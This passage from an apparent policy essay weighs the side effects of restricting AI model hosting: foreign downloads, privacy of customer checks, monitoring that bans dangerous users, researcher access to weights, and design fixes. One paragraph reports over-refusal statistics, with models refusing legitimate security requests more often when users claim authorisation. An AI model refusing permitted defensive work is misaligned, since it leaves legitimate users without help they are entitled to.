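Some people fear that American restrictions will send foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. Chinese models made up 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American models 15.8%, according to a Stanford analysis summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The Chinese share had reached 41% by August 2026 (Stan 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*).

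Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads before the June order and Hugging Face's trouble with refusals, so neither event can explain the lead. Price, quality and the American laboratories' preference for closed models are more likely causes. Downloads are also a poor measure of foreign customers, since American companies and automated programs download models too.

The June order gave foreign companies a new reason to avoid American hosted models, because it covered foreign persons regardless of their conduct. A French bank that had done nothing wrong lost access too. Using a Chinese supplier would only partly protect the bank from this kind of risk. It could keep any weights it had downloaded, but Beijing's draft export controls could delay the next version.

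### Privacy and outside research

A provider that must know its customers has to collect documents from all of them, including the great majority who pose no risk. To obey the June order selectively, a provider would also have needed every user's nationality. A data breach would expose people as well as companies, and journalists or dissidents might stop using the service. Checks on workloads pose a similar risk to companies with trade secrets. Gomes cites Vipra (2024), who warns that governments could use controls built for one purpose to monitor or shut down other lawful computing.

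The Little Tech Association says that rural hospitals, factories and public agencies can keep control of their data by hosting their own models. A permissioned runtime with confidential hardware can provide some of the same privacy. A hosting ban that allowed self-hosting would preserve this benefit for organisations with the machines and staff to run a model, which rural hospitals often lack.

Monitoring can also help developers find and ban dangerous users, a benefit that defenders of open models tend to play down. CBS News reported that Anthropic had found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and had banned and reported the accounts. Krikorian (2026) argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Anthropic's chief executive fears were never customers,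 but the banned accounts suggest that at least some dangerous users are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models generally lack this oversight.

If developers stopped publishing weights, safety researchers outside the big laboratories could not record a new model's internal activity, remove parts of it, or test how easily fine-tuning strips its safeguards, because an ordinary API returns only answers. Researchers developed the methods for recognising derivative models by experimenting on published models, so strict restrictions would make it harder to develop the tools needed to enforce them.

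Researchers' need for weights doesn't justify publishing every model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests judging a release by its marginal risk, or how much it adds to the danger from existing models and technologies, and warns that small additions can build up to a large one. The need for weights is therefore a strong reason to release a model that adds little danger, but a weaker reason to publish a much more dangerous one, which researchers could study under supervision.

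### What careful design can fix

| Side effect | Design that would reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of legitimate security work | Verify defenders' accounts before an incident | Defenders without approval; attackers who pose as defenders |
| Higher costs for startups | Narrow the ban to particular models or sensitive uses | Loss of the cheapest model for some tasks |
| Pressure on small hosts | Exempt them, or provide shared checking services | A loophole, or some fixed cost |
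| Sudden loss of a hosted model | Advance notice; block only the dangerous function | The developer's or government's power to switch it off |
| Dependence on foreign clouds | Fund computing and oversight in poorer countries | Dependence on chips from a few makers |
| Loss of privacy | Collect less data; let outsiders inspect the checks | Some record of who uses the service |
| Loss of research access | Give vetted researchers supervised access to the weights | Independent study without the developer's permission |

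Verification in advance would help defenders most. Campbell and colleagues found that 21.8% of requests mentioning the user's authorisation were refused, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When they removed the claim from those same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Developers therefore have to record a defender's status in the account, where the model's safeguards can rely on it, instead of depending on a claim in the prompt. OpenAI announced that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. The programme would have helped far more if Hugging Face had joined before the attack.

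An approval list can also be unfair. The first organisations that Commerce allowed to use Mythos 5 again were American, so a hospital in Kenya facing the same attackers could not get access. A published standard, quick decisions and a right to appeal would help such applicants. Appeals would also help customers whom a host has cut off because of a false alarm, though a small firm could lose its own customers while it waits for a decision.

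Ten working days' notice, the EU's normal minimum for a developer to respond, would give businesses time to move, but it would also give misusers time to act. Blocking one function avoids most of this problem. When Fable's classifier stops a hacking request, the request now goes to the older Opus 4.8. A similar arrangement in June could have kept Fable available for legal or medical work, but it would not have met the order as Commerce wrote it.

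Thresholds protect small hosts by exempting them, but people who want a banned model can then use those hosts. Shared compliance services would let the rules cover every host. Gomes proposes regional consortia, based on the bodies that distribute internet addresses, so that smaller countries can pool the expertise needed to verify compliance. Small hosts could do the same. The Little Tech Association would limit the rules by use. Under its proposal, federal agencies could set tougher requirements for using models controlled by a foreign adversary in government systems or critical infrastructure, but hosting such a model in the United States would not by itself trigger them. This would spare most startups but do almost nothing to stop a criminal from running the model on a rented server.

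To protect privacy, Gomes would give civil-society groups seats in the oversight body, access to its audit logs and the right to challenge decisions before independent reviewers. This would make abuse easier to detect, but the provider would still need to know something about its customers.

Revocable access makes users depend on the developer, and no design can remove that dependence. A developer that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a hospital, by mistake or because a government tells it to. A permissioned runtime can reduce the dependence with a longer renewal interval, but revocation then takes longer.
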